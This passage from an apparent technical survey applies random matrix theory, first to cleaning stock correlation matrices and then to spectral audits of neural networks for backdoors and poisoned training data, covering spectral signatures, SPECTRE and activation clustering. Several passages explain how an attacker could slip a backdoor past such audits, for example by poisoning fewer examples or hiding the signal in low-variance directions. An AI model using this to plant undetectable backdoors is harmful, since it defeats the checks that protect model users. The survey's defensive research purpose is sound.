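Linear shrinkage mixes the measured matrix E with the identity matrix I, giving (1 − α)E + αI. Each eigenvalue λ becomes (1 − α)λ + α. With α = 0.5, an eigenvalue of 0.15 rises to about 0.57, but the market eigenvalue falls from 61 to 31. A variant by Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf avoids much of this reduction by replacing the identity with a matrix in which every pair of stocks has the average correlation.

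Cleaning the correlation matrix makes risk forecasts much more accurate. Plerou and colleagues built portfolios from 1994 correlations and measured their risk in 1995. With the raw matrix, the realised variance exceeded the prediction by 170%. When they kept only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues fell outside the noise range, the excess was 25%.

Bouchaud and Potters compared four cleaning methods by realised risk, because an accurate forecast doesn't guarantee a safer portfolio. The two methods based on random matrix theory, one of which was clipping, did slightly better overall than the two kinds of shrinkage, but the ranking depended on the task. Clipping was the best when the expected gains followed the day's actual returns and the worst when they were random. Bouchaud and Potters described plain shrinkage with α = 0.5 as "difficult to beat". Bun, Bouchaud and Potters later found, in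 *Cleaning large Correlation Matrices* (2016), that a rotationally invariant estimator, which adjusts each eigenvalue using the whole spectrum, did better on financial data than all earlier methods.

These methods are still used. *Correlation Structures and Regime Shifts in Nordic Stock Markets* (2026) clips eigenvalues at the Marchenko-Pastur edge and then applies shrinkage. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) lists neuroscience, genomics and climate research among the other fields that clean correlation matrices.

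Clipping, plain shrinkage and the rotationally invariant estimator correct the eigenvalues but leave the noisy eigenvectors unchanged. In *Cleaning correlation matrices with external information*, Valeyre (2026) corrects the leading eigenvectors using groups known in advance, such as bonds or currencies. The method finds the combination of assets with the largest variance within each group and restricts the leading eigenvectors to mixtures of these combinations. On 47 futures contracts between 1993 and 2018, it gave a Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) of 1.28, compared with 1.24 for the rotationally invariant estimator and 1.17 for the raw matrix.

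The gain is small, and Valeyre warns that the method erases any real structure not described by the groups. This would make it dangerous for an auditor to use, since a hidden backdoor is unlikely to be in any list of known groups.

### The dispute over the bulk

Laloux and colleagues concluded that fewer than 6% of the eigenvectors appeared to carry information. Kwapień, Drożdż and Oświęcimka, in *The bulk of the stock market correlation matrix is not pure noise* (2005), objected that this share depends on the amount of data. They took five-minute returns of 100 large US companies over about two years, which gave 406 times as many time points as stocks. They then cut the same data into short windows with three times as many time points as stocks, and averaged the windows' spectra. In both cases they first removed the two strongest components.

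| Time points per stock in the matrix | Noise range | Eigenvalues inside | True variance needed for an outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 to 2.49 | 89% | 1.58 |
| 406 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 49% | 1.05 |

The last column applies the detection threshold from the spiked model. A group of stocks with a true variance of 1.3 along its common direction would produce no outlier in the short windows but an obvious one in the full data. Many eigenvalues looked like noise in the short windows only because the noise range was wide.

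The mismatch could also have arisen because turbulent periods tend to last, so successive returns are not independent and the effective sample is smaller than the nominal one. Drożdż, Kwapień and Oświęcimka (2007), in *Empirics versus RMT in financial cross-correlations*, tested this by joining the end of each stock's series to its beginning and rotating each series by a different random amount. This keeps the order of returns within each stock but breaks the alignment between stocks. After the rotation, the spectrum matched the noise range, and they concluded that the original mismatch was "entirely due to the real cross-correlations".

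That conclusion is a little too strong. Rotation also breaks up volatility shared by all stocks, which can widen a spectrum even when the stocks' price moves are uncorrelated. In their second test, they rotated the series only by whole trading days, which kept the daily rhythm of activity aligned, and the spectrum was more than twice as wide as after free rotation. Some of the excess in the original data may therefore come from shared timing. The main finding still holds, because independent series would not produce a bulk that lies half outside the noise range.

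In *Signal and Noise in Financial Correlation Matrices* (2003), Burda and Jurkiewicz reanalyzed the 406 stocks and found structure in the bulk without more data. They used exact relations between the true and measured spectra. The simplest is that the variance of the measured eigenvalues equals the variance of the true ones plus γ, when the eigenvalues average 1. For these stocks, noise contributes 0.31, and any variance above that is genuine.

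The variance of the eigenvalues measures the total amount of structure but doesn't show which directions contain it. It would also be of little use for detecting a single weak backdoor. With 512 coordinates and 5,000 samples, one direction with a true variance of 1.3 adds less than 0.0002 to it, while noise adds 0.10.

A good fit to the Marchenko-Pastur curve is weak evidence that data is noise. Livan, Alfarano and Scalas (2011), in *The fine structure of spectral properties for random correlation matrices*, simulated stocks in weakly correlated groups. The groups' eigenvalues merged into a single bulk, which the curve could often fit well despite the correlations. For 396 real stocks, the curve fitted poorly when it used the data's actual dimensions and a variance of 1, and reasonably well only when both were free to vary.

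The gap test from nuclear physics is no more decisive. Plerou and colleagues fitted the gaps between eigenvalues of a stock correlation matrix with a parameter that is 1 for random matrices and 0 for independent eigenvalues, and obtained 0.99 ± 0.02. But the random-matrix formula for these gaps holds for a very wide class of matrices, which is why it worked for nuclei. A matrix with weak genuine correlations can therefore pass the test too.

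Bouchaud and Potters, who co-wrote the 1998 study, later conceded much of this. On 500 US stocks they found the noise law's prediction "not very good", even after accounting for the large eigenvalues. A model with sectors of many sizes, a few large and many small, fitted much better. They still recommended cleaning, because it lowered realised risk. Cleaning can help even though the weak sectors exist, because an investor with three observations per stock can't identify them and does better to average them away.

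Correlations change over time, which limits how many of these cases a longer history can settle. Bouchaud and Potters found that the market eigenvector moves over about 100 days by more than measurement noise can explain. In *Random, but not so much* (2007), Martins found that a model with drifting correlations fitted the eigenvalues of 38 Brazilian stocks better than the Marchenko-Pastur law did. That result is suggestive at most, because 38 stocks is a small number for a law about large matrices, and the model fitted almost as well without drift.

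Gómez Morales (2026), in *Analysis of the Principal Components of Correlation Matrices*, studied S&P 500 stocks from 2012 to 2023 in short windows and identified the COVID period as a distinct market state using 40-day windows. Windows this short can show sudden changes, but their correlation estimates are very noisy. Forty days of returns give at most 39 non-zero eigenvalues, however many stocks there are. None of the summaries based on leading eigenvalues and eigenvectors accurately reproduced the market states that Gómez Morales found by grouping whole correlation matrices.

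### How far the analogy holds for an auditor

An auditor has an advantage over an investor because a finished network does not drift while someone studies it. As long as the auditor can draw more inputs of the same kind, collecting more activations will keep narrowing the noise range. The rotation test could also be applied to activations, by rotating each coordinate's values along the token sequence by a different amount. Unlike shuffling, this would preserve the dependence between neighbouring tokens, but it would still miss bursts that affect many coordinates at once.

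Interpreting the outliers is much harder in a network. Plerou and colleagues could look up each company's industry, and even the Latin American group made sense once they knew where the firms did business. An auditor seldom has a comparable list of what a network's directions should represent. The auditor also has no good substitute for checking against later returns. Splitting the activations in half shows whether a direction appears in both halves, but a direction created by poisoned examples scattered through the data will appear in both, and so will any ordinary feature.

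In the finance studies, nobody was trying to keep a sector's eigenvalue inside the noise range, but an attacker who expects a spectral audit can also try to hide the signal by poisoning fewer examples. In the earlier example with 5,000 samples, cutting the poisoned share from 5% to 1% is enough to hide a squared shift of 10. If the backdoor still works at that rate, the attack succeeds and the audit misses it.

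Clipping is sensible for an investor because ignoring a weak sector makes the portfolio only slightly worse, but an auditor who also treats the bulk as noise could miss the entire attack.

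## Does the noise model fit a trained network?

A noise edge is meaningful only if the noise has the form the formula assumes. Weights have this form before training, because developers usually fill each weight matrix with independent random numbers of equal variance. The singular values then follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. Training makes the weights depend on one another, and activations violate the law's assumptions in several ways.

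### How much of a trained weight matrix still looks random

In image networks, much of the randomness survives training. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, trained small classifiers on CIFAR-10 and also examined the large published networks AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19. In their main example, a 512-by-512 matrix from the middle of a small network, most singular values after training still formed a bulk much like the initial one, and some larger values lay outside it.

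The untrained matrix fitted the Marchenko-Pastur curve with no free parameters. The trained one did not, so Thamm and colleagues set the lower edge to the smallest observed singular value, then varied the upper edge and the variance until the curve fitted the bulk. Because they adjusted the curve to fit, the match is weaker evidence, as with the fitted curve for stock correlations.

Other tests needed no fitted edge and instead compared the gaps between neighbouring singular values with Wigner's formula. The gaps agreed with the formula in every layer that Thamm and colleagues tested, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.99. But the stock-market studies showed that matrices with real structure can also pass gap tests, and *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning* (2024) gives a reason specific to networks. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training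 method, computes each update from a small random batch of examples, and this randomness makes eigenvalues repel each other during learning. Wigner's formula describes this repulsion, so agreement with it is little help in finding where the noise ends.

Singular vectors give a more informative test. In a matrix of independent Gaussian noise, each singular vector is equally likely to point in any direction. The entries of a unit-length singular vector with 512 entries are then approximately normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√512, or about 0.044. Physicists call this the Porter-Thomas distribution. Thamm and colleagues compared the entries of each singular vector with this distribution using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They averaged the p-values over 15 neighbouring vectors. Random vectors give an average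 near 0.5, while a vector concentrated on a few coordinates gives a value near zero.

In the fully connected layers of both the small and large networks, vectors with small and medium singular values looked random. The p-values dropped for the largest singular values, which suggests that training had stored information there. *Random matrix theory analysis of neural network weight matrices*, a later study of image networks, also found significant deviations only among the largest singular values.

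A learned direction can still pass the Porter-Thomas test if its entries are distributed like Gaussian noise. Thamm and colleagues give an extreme case, in which one network learns to copy another whose weights are random. A perfect copy would match every random-matrix prediction, although its weights contain everything it has learned.

Small changes are also hard to see. Thamm and colleagues trained some networks in the lazy learning regime, where the weights barely move from their starting values. The spectrum of the second hidden layer hardly changed, and its singular vectors still looked random. Yet the network classified 50.4% of test images correctly, compared with 55.2% for a normally trained one, and restoring that layer's initial weights cut accuracy to 42.3%. The layer had learned something useful that no test of the full matrix detected. Thamm and colleagues suggest subtracting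 the initial weights and analysing the difference, which they found contains a random bulk and a few informative directions. An auditor can do something similar by subtracting the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model.

### Spectra without an edge

A bulk with a few outliers describes some networks well but many others poorly. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, examined the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of the weight matrix W. In LeNet5, a digit-recognition network from the 1990s, one layer had a bulk that ended near 3.5, a thin scatter of eigenvalues up to 5, and several clear outliers, the largest near 25. In AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large network they examined, the eigenvalues thinned out gradually over a wide range.

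Such a spectrum has a heavy tail. In the simplest version, the density of eigenvalues falls as a power law, λ^(−α). The share of eigenvalues above x that also lie above 2x is then 2^(1−α) for every x, so the tail has no natural place for a threshold.

*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates α at about 2.85 for Llama-3.1, which makes the share about 28%. If the top half of a matrix's eigenvalues followed this law exactly, the largest would be about 20 times the median with 512 eigenvalues and about 62 times with 4,096. In a square matrix of independent noise, the largest is about 6 times the median at either size. An auditor using the Marchenko-Pastur edge would flag many ordinary directions in the heavy-tailed matrix, and more of them in larger models.

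Martin and Mahoney modelled these spectra with random matrices whose entries have heavy tails, with the probability of an entry of size x falling as 1/x^(1+μ). When μ is above 4, the bulk still has an edge in the limit of large matrices, but at ordinary sizes the edge is hard to tell from the tail. When μ is below 4, the bulk has no edge and the largest eigenvalue no longer follows the Tracy-Widom law, so a Tracy-Widom p-value is meaningless.

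However, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, note that real weight matrices have heavy-tailed eigenvalues but not heavy-tailed entries. They propose a model in which the tail comes from structure in the matrix as a whole. In this model, the more structure training imposes, the more weakly the eigenvalues repel each other and the heavier the tail becomes. Power laws in the training data might also contribute, but they are unlikely to be the only cause, because different architectures trained on the same dataset don't have similar tails.

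Researchers disagree about whether the tails are power laws. Thamm and colleagues ruled out a power law in six of the eight spectra they tested. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) found one attention matrix whose tail was significantly heavier than an exponential in every training setup. It also cites an earlier finding that no test can reliably distinguish a power law from a log-normal distribution without an exceptionally large dataset. Hodgkinson and colleagues favour a truncated power law for weights, proportional to λ^(−α)e^(−βλ), which makes eigenvalues well above 1/β rare.

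None of these distributions has a sharp end, so the dispute matters less to an auditor than it might seem, and rejecting a power law does not show that the Marchenko-Pastur edge is valid. Nishikawa and colleagues chose three types of image network because Thamm and colleagues had rejected the heavy-tailed hypothesis for them. They added a Tracy-Widom correction to the fitted edge and calculated how closely each singular vector above it should match the true signal. As they kept more singular values, a weighted average of these overlaps tracked test accuracy, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.93. This is only weak support for the thresholds, because both quantities tend to rise and then level off as one keeps more of the matrix.

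The number of outliers also depends on harmless choices. In the second layer of the same kind of network, Nishikawa and colleagues counted 20 of 512 singular values above the threshold after training on handwritten digits, and 95 after training on CIFAR-10. Smaller training batches produced more and larger outliers, although accuracy barely changed (98.43% with batches of 64 and 98.24% with batches of 256). Martin and Mahoney changed the spectrum of a small version of AlexNet from random-looking to heavy-tailed by reducing the batch size from 500 to 2. Two honest suppliers could therefore deliver models with very different outlier counts.

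Fine-tuning may hardly change the shape of the spectrum. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1 with Tulu-3, a model that other developers made by training Llama-3.1 further, and found nearly identical spectra with almost the same α. This similarity helps them trace which base model a network came from, but it is discouraging for an auditor, because a backdoor added in fine-tuning would probably leave the spectrum's shape unchanged too.

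### Singular values below the bulk

Most spectral tests cover only values above the noise range. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found that transformers also depart from the random prediction at the bottom of the spectrum. They studied BERT, Pythia (410 million parameters) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters).

The fit differed greatly between matrices in the same model. Transformers use attention to move information between tokens, and the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which had clear outliers above the bulk. The matrices that process attention's output mostly stayed within the noise range. An auditor therefore can't check one matrix and assume the rest behave the same way.

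Some matrices also had singular values below the lower edge, including the "up-projection", which expands each activation into a longer vector. A square noise matrix has singular values down to zero, so none can fall below the edge. But BERT's up-projection has four times as many rows as columns, and independent noise in that shape gives singular values no smaller than about a third of the largest. A value below the edge means that the layer suppresses some direction more than a random matrix would.

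To test whether these departures were meaningful, Staats and colleagues ran text through each model and computed the covariance matrix of the activations entering each layer. For every singular vector of the weights, they recorded its largest scalar product with any eigenvector of that covariance matrix. This overlap exceeded 0.5 for both the largest and smallest singular values of BERT's up-projection, whereas chance would give about 0.12 in 768 dimensions. It was considerably lower for singular values inside the noise range. In Pythia, the largest singular directions began to align with the activations within the first 1,000 training updates, but the smallest did so only late in training.

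Staats and colleagues then sorted each matrix's singular values into tenths by size, set one tenth to zero in all matrices of a given type, and measured how much worse Pythia became at predicting text. Removing the largest tenth was very harmful for every matrix type. In the up-projections and the matching down-projections, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle.

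Fine-tuning made the small singular values more important. When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth from BERT before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions, accuracy hardly changed. Removing the same tenth after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues infer that fine-tuning works mainly through these directions. That doesn't quite follow, because a model that loses the directions before fine-tuning may learn to do without them. None of these models had a backdoor, but the results are a good reason to test the lower edge of the spectrum as well as the upper one.

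Cancedda (2024) found that, in the language models studied, directions with the smallest singular values carry the signals that create attention sinks, which are tokens that draw attention from many others. Suppressing sizeable parts of the spectrum did little harm as long as the attention sinks still worked.

The bulk also affects accuracy. When Nishikawa and colleagues removed the singular values inside the noise range from a digit classifier, its accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.2%, more than tripling its errors. This drop does not prove that the noise range contained learned information, because later layers can learn to rely on the output of untrained ones. Staats and colleagues showed this by training an image network while leaving its first two layers at their random starting values. It reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a fully trained version. They then set singular values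 in the first two layers of each network to zero until 80% of their sum was gone. The partly frozen network fell to random guessing, while the fully trained one still scored 50%. Removing a direction can therefore show that the network needs it, but not that training (or an attacker) put it there.

### Why activations fit worse than weights

Even a network with random weights can produce activations that don't resemble independent noise. *Mind the Gap*, a study of untrained attention layers, describes how all tokens can converge to a single representation as they pass through the network. It also identifies a separate collapse that occurs as the context gets longer.

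Such dependence between tokens lowers the effective sample size, which raises the noise edge. For 10,000 tokens with 512 coordinates and a noise variance of 1, the edge is about 1.50 if the tokens are independent, but about 2.94 if they carry only as much information as 1,000 independent ones. For example, if the data consisted of 1,000 independent activations, each repeated ten times, about 126 of the 512 eigenvalues would lie above 1.50, even though the true variance is the same in every direction. Using the correct edge removes these false alarms, but a spike then needs a true variance of 1.72 to be detectable, compared with 1.23 for independent tokens.

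Activations also have very unequal variances. Liu, Paquette and Sous, in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations*, found power-law spectra in transformers, with exponents below 1 that increased from layer to layer and during fine-tuning. Suppose the variance of the i-th strongest direction is proportional to i^(−0.8), scaled so that 512 directions have an average variance of 1. The variances then run from 39 down to 0.27, and 59 of them exceed the nominal edge of 1.50 even without tampering or sampling noise. Estimating the noise variance from the median eigenvalue would lower the edge to about 0.7, and roughly 150 directions would exceed it.

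The same spectrum can also hide an attack. If poisoned examples raised the variance along the weakest direction from 0.27 to 1.27, it would grow nearly fivefold but stay below 1.50. Whitening would reveal the change by rescaling the data so that clean activations have equal variance in every direction, but the auditor needs clean data to do this.

Power-law spectra also make individual directions hard to identify. In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) took activations from ResNet18, an image network, and recomputed the eigenvectors from random subsets of neurons. As the subsets shrank, fewer of the leading eigenvectors matched the true ones, and the rest became mixtures of many directions. The same mathematics applies when an auditor has too few inputs, so directions further down the spectrum may be too blurred to interpret,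 even if they are real.

A few very large coordinates, such as the first token's huge activation in many language models, cause a different problem. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 100 in a single coordinate, and everything else is independent noise with variance 1. That coordinate has a variance of about 100, and the largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is never smaller than its largest single-coordinate variance. The auditor would therefore see an eigenvalue at least 66 times the edge. Like any strong spike, this eigenvalue would also inflate a noise estimate based on the average eigenvalue, which would raise the edge from 1.50 to 1.79 in this example.

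Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation puts the large one on the same scale as the others, but it also shrinks that coordinate's ordinary variation, and any weak signal in it, by a factor of ten. Discarding extreme values is risky too, because a trigger might produce them and because some are essential to a clean model. Apple's *The Super Weight* reports that removing a single weight from Llama-7B left it unable to produce meaningful text, while removing thousands of other outlier weights, including larger ones, did far less harm.

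Classes also create outlier eigenvalues. A well-trained classifier tends to gather the activations of each class around a class mean and to spread the means apart at equal angles, a pattern called neural collapse. The means of ten equally common classes sum to zero when measured from their overall average, so they span at most nine directions. A clean ten-class classifier can therefore have up to nine outliers from its classes alone.

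These outliers appear even when the classes are close together. If every class mean lies at distance d from the overall average, the differences between classes add a variance of d²/9 along each of the nine directions. With 10,000 images and 512 coordinates, all nine eigenvalues rise above the bulk once d exceeds about 1.4 noise standard deviations. A tenth outlier might come from poisoned images or from a natural subgroup.

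Analysing one class at a time, as Tran and colleagues did, removes the differences between class means, but this is harder in language models. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) showed that neural collapse extends to these models, with each possible next token acting as a class. There are usually far more possible tokens than coordinates, so the class means can add variance in every direction. Many tokens are also too rare for an auditor to estimate their means.

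### Checks to run before trusting an edge

An auditor can test most of these assumptions directly. To check for dependence between tokens, the auditor can keep one token per document and recompute the spectrum. Suppose the 10,000 tokens in the example came from 1,000 documents. If the tokens were independent, the largest noise eigenvalue would rise from about 1.50 to 2.94, as the formula predicts for the smaller sample. If all ten tokens in each document had the same activation, it would be about 2.94 both before and after. Real data should fall between these two cases.

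Other failures need their own checks, and most can cause both false alarms and misses.

| Check | Sign of failure | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot the spectrum against the fitted curve | The eigenvalues thin out gradually, with no sharp end | Ordinary directions in the tail exceed the edge | Raising the cut-off above the tail hides moderate spikes |
| Apply the Porter-Thomas test to weight vectors inside the bulk | Vectors inside the bulk have non-random entries | None directly | The bulk contains learned directions that the edge ignores |
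| Look below the lower edge of non-square weight matrices | Some singular values are smaller than noise allows | None from a test of the upper edge | Changes that suppress a direction go unnoticed |
| Keep one token per document | The largest noise eigenvalue rises less than predicted | The nominal edge is too low, so noise exceeds it | The corrected edge requires stronger spikes |
| Estimate the noise variance from the mean and from the median | The two estimates disagree | A low estimate puts the edge too low | A high estimate puts the edge too high |
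| List the variance of each coordinate | A few coordinates dwarf the rest | The large coordinates look like spikes | They inflate the noise estimate and hide weaker spikes |
| Subtract class means and recompute | Several outliers disappear | Class differences look like tampering | Strong class directions can mask a poisoned group |

The noise model may fit poorly even if the network passes all of these checks, so the auditor should also run the whole procedure on trusted activations. This gives the real false alarm rate, which may be far from the nominal 1% or 5%. For weights, the auditor can use clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Shuffled copies of the activations are a poorer substitute for trusted ones because shuffling removes the dependence between tokens.

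The auditor can measure misses by planting a weak signal in the trusted activations. They choose a direction, draw one random number per document, and add that multiple of the direction to all of the document's tokens. Using one number per document gives the planted signal the same kind of dependence as real text. With 10,000 independent tokens, a planted variance of 0.5 on top of noise with variance 1 should produce an eigenvalue near 1.65, above the edge of 1.50. With only 1,000 effective samples, the same signal's eigenvalue would not separate from the bulk. The auditor should repeat this in several directions, because a signal that is detectable where clean activations vary little may be undetectable where they vary widely.

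## Screening a training set for poisoned examples

Besides testing whether a direction exceeds the noise, an auditor who has the training data can find the examples that lie far along that direction, inspect them and delete them. The best-known way to do this is the spectral signature method of Tran and colleagues. It assumes that some examples are poisoned and removes the ones most likely to be, without using a noise edge.

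### The spectral signature procedure

The auditor needs an upper limit on the number of examples an attacker could have poisoned in any one class. The procedure then has seven steps.

1. Train the network on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. For each class, run the examples with that label through the network and record their activations at a late layer.
3. Subtract the class's mean activation from each activation and stack the results as the rows of a table.
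4. Compute the table's top right singular vector v, which is the direction in which the class varies most.
5. Give each example the score (v·(a − ā))², where a is its activation and ā is the class mean.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed limit.
7. Retrain the network from new random weights on the remaining data.

The first step is meant to produce a backdoored network, because the trigger stands out only after training has amplified it. The score is squared because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so poisoned examples can lie at either end. The factor of 1.5 allows for some clean examples that also have high scores.

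The procedure always removes examples, even from a clean class. With a limit of 250, it would delete 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, about 3,750 of 50,000, although the attacker may have poisoned only one class. Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, object that the defender has to know the share of poisoned examples and the class they target. An upper limit on the number of poisoned examples is enough in principle, but if it is set too high, the procedure removes more clean data than necessary.

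### When the poisoned group is certain to separate

Tran and colleagues proved a lemma that gives a sufficient condition for the method to work. Let ε be the poisoned fraction of a class (less than half), Δ the difference between the mean activations of the clean and poisoned groups, and σ² the largest variance that either group has in any direction. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then a single cut-off along v separates the groups almost completely. At most a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond it, and at most a fraction ε of the poisoned ones fall short of it.

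The proof starts by showing that v points roughly along Δ. The poisoned group adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ, while the spread within the groups contributes at most σ² in any direction. Since v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along v must be at least as large as the variance along Δ. This gives

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v·Δ)².

If the lemma's condition holds, (v·Δ)² is at least two-thirds of ‖Δ‖², and therefore at least 4σ²/ε. The two group means are then at least 2σ/√ε apart along v. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction ε of each group lies further than σ/√ε from its mean along v, so a cut halfway between the means leaves nearly all of each group on its own side.

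At 5% poisoning, the condition requires a shift of about 11σ. This version assumes the auditor knows the true means and covariances. A second version, for a finite sample, replaces the constant 6 with 10, which raises the required shift to about 14σ. The number of examples it needs grows with the number of coordinates divided by ε.

Both figures are far above the shift of 2.6σ at which a spike becomes visible in the earlier example of 5,000 activations with 512 coordinates. Much of the gap comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution and so allows for many more extreme values than Gaussian noise produces. The lemma requires a squared shift of 120, but in that Gaussian example, deleting the 375 examples with the highest scores would remove about 130 of the 250 poisoned ones at a squared shift of 10, about 236 at 20, and practically all of them at 40.

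### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet image network. For each attack, they took images from one class, stamped each with a coloured pixel, X or L, and added 250 or 500 of them to the training set with another class's label. They used eight pairs of classes. One attack labelled planes with a grey pixel as birds, and another labelled cars with a brown pixel as cats.

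Adding the planes raised the bird class's top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, and adding the cars raised the cat class's from 1,017 to 1,884. After poisoning, the second singular values were 1,207 for birds and 1,031 for cats, close to the old top values. This suggests that the poison created a new top direction and the old one became the second.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Same error in a clean network |
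|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes labelled as birds | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Planes labelled as birds | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cars labelled as cats | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cars labelled as cats | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Ships labelled as frogs | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Accuracy on clean test images stayed at about 92–93% after retraining. The retrained network showed almost no backdoor, even though the removal left 57 poisoned plane images in the training set.

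These attacks seem not to have met the lemma's condition. If the poisoned classes contained 500 poisoned images each, as in the paper's plots, the reported changes in the class means imply shifts of about 4.0σ for the planes and 5.6σ for the cars. The lemma requires 8.1σ at that poisoning rate. The method can therefore succeed with shifts much smaller than the lemma needs to guarantee success.

A harmless subgroup can also displace the top direction. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and poisoning it with cars. Their method removed every poisoned car in all eight tests. A conference reviewer of their paper remained unconvinced, because the tests included neither harmless outliers nor a class made up of sharply distinct groups. The objection is fair, because the score depends only on how far an example lies along v, so a small, distinctive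 group of clean images could score the same as a poisoned group. Deleting the clean group would make the network worse at recognising such images. The reviewer also noted that no test included an attacker who knew about the defence.

### Poison in a direction where clean data vary little

If clean data varied equally in every direction, any poisoned group would create the direction of greatest variance. Chan and Ong proved this for a model in which a fraction ε of the data contains a fixed signal μ and everything else is noise with the same variance η in every direction. The matrix of average products between coordinates is then εμμᵀ plus η times the identity, and its top eigenvector is μ however small ε is. (With a finite sample, the spike also has to exceed the detection threshold.)

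Real activations do not fit this model. Suppose a class has a clean variance of 100 along one direction, perhaps because some birds fly and others perch, and a variance of 1 along another. If 5% of the examples are poisoned and lie 8 units away along the second direction, they raise its variance from 1 to about 4. The top singular vector still points along the first direction, so the method deletes images of unusually posed birds and leaves most of the poisoned examples in place. An auditor who looked along the second direction would see the poisoned group immediately, because it lies eight clean standard deviations from the rest.

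Hayase, Kong and colleagues found in *SPECTRE* (2021) that this is common. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with trucks labelled as deer and a single coloured pixel as the trigger. The table shows attack success on the final network.

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

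The spectral signature method failed with about 64 to 256 poisoned images. With fewer, the attack did not work. At 125 images the defence seemed to make the attack stronger, which Hayase and colleagues attribute to the defence removing clean images. But deleting 188 clean images would raise the poisoned share of the class only from 2.44% to 2.53%, so ordinary variation between training runs may explain much of the apparent increase.

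The failure at 250 images is hard to reconcile with Tran and colleagues' results, where screening usually left few or none of the same number of poisoned images in the training set. The two studies used different triggers and pairs of classes, and either difference could affect how clearly the poisoned images stand out from the variation among clean ones.

### How SPECTRE finds it

SPECTRE whitens the activations so that the clean data has a variance of 1 in every direction. In the bird example, this would shrink the variance of the first direction from 100 to 1 and leave that of the poisoned direction at about 4, making the poisoned direction the top one.

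The auditor doesn't know which examples are clean. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class would set every variance to 1, including the variance along the poisoned direction, so the spectrum would no longer show the poison. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which approximately recovers the clean mean and covariance even if a small fraction of the data is arbitrary. The estimator's guarantee assumes that the clean data are Gaussian. In one test with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 124 with the robust estimate and 51 with the ordinary covariance.

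The number of examples needed for robust estimation grows with the square of the number of coordinates, divided by ε². The activations had 4,096 coordinates, whose square is about 17 million, but each class had only 5,000 examples. Hayase and colleagues therefore first projected the activations onto their top k singular directions.

The projection discards the poisoned direction if k, the number of directions kept, is too small, and the estimate fails if k is large enough to include directions in which clean data are far from Gaussian. Defending against one attack required a k of at least 85, while another required at most 55. SPECTRE therefore tries each value up to a maximum. For each one, it removes the suspects, whitens the whole class using the covariance of the remaining examples, and computes the average outlier score. It keeps the k with the highest average, because poisoned suspects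 should lie very far out once they no longer affect the covariance. Choosing k this way removed 98% of the poison on average and 87% in the worst case. With k fixed at 20, the average was 77%, and the method removed nothing in at least one attack.

The same calculation can identify the class under attack, because that class has the highest average score. Hayase and colleagues report that it found the right class in every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time.

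After whitening, a poisoned group may occupy one direction or several. Projecting onto the top direction misses the others, while using an activation's full length adds noise from directions with no poison. SPECTRE uses a compromise called the quantum entropy score (the name comes from the mathematics and involves no quantum physics). It computes the covariance of the whitened data and gives a direction with variance λ the weight

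exp(4(λ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1)),

where λ₁ is the largest variance. A direction with no excess variance gets a weight of 1, one with half the maximum excess gets about 7, and the top direction gets about 55. The score is the weighted sum of an example's squared coordinates, divided by the total weight.

In one test with 500 poisoned images, scoring by the top direction alone left 118 of them in the data, scoring by full length left 3, and the quantum entropy score left none. In a weaker attack with 62 poisoned images, the three methods left 5, 22 and 5.

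SPECTRE also worked on faint striped triggers, where the spectral signature method failed even with 500 poisoned images. When the poisoned images kept plausible labels, SPECTRE removed all of them in each of the nine reported settings, which had between 62 and 250 poisoned images. These results are strong, but they all come from CIFAR-10, and the auditor still has to supply a value for ε.

### Activation clustering

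Activation clustering looks directly for a second group within a class. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) takes the last hidden layer's activations for one class, reduces them to ten coordinates, and splits them into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm alternates between assigning each point to the nearer of two centres and updating the centres, until the centres stop moving.

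On handwritten digits with 10% poisoning, the clusters matched the clean and poisoned images almost perfectly. The method also separated poisoned film reviews from clean ones, where a made-up signature at the end of a positive review triggered a negative label.

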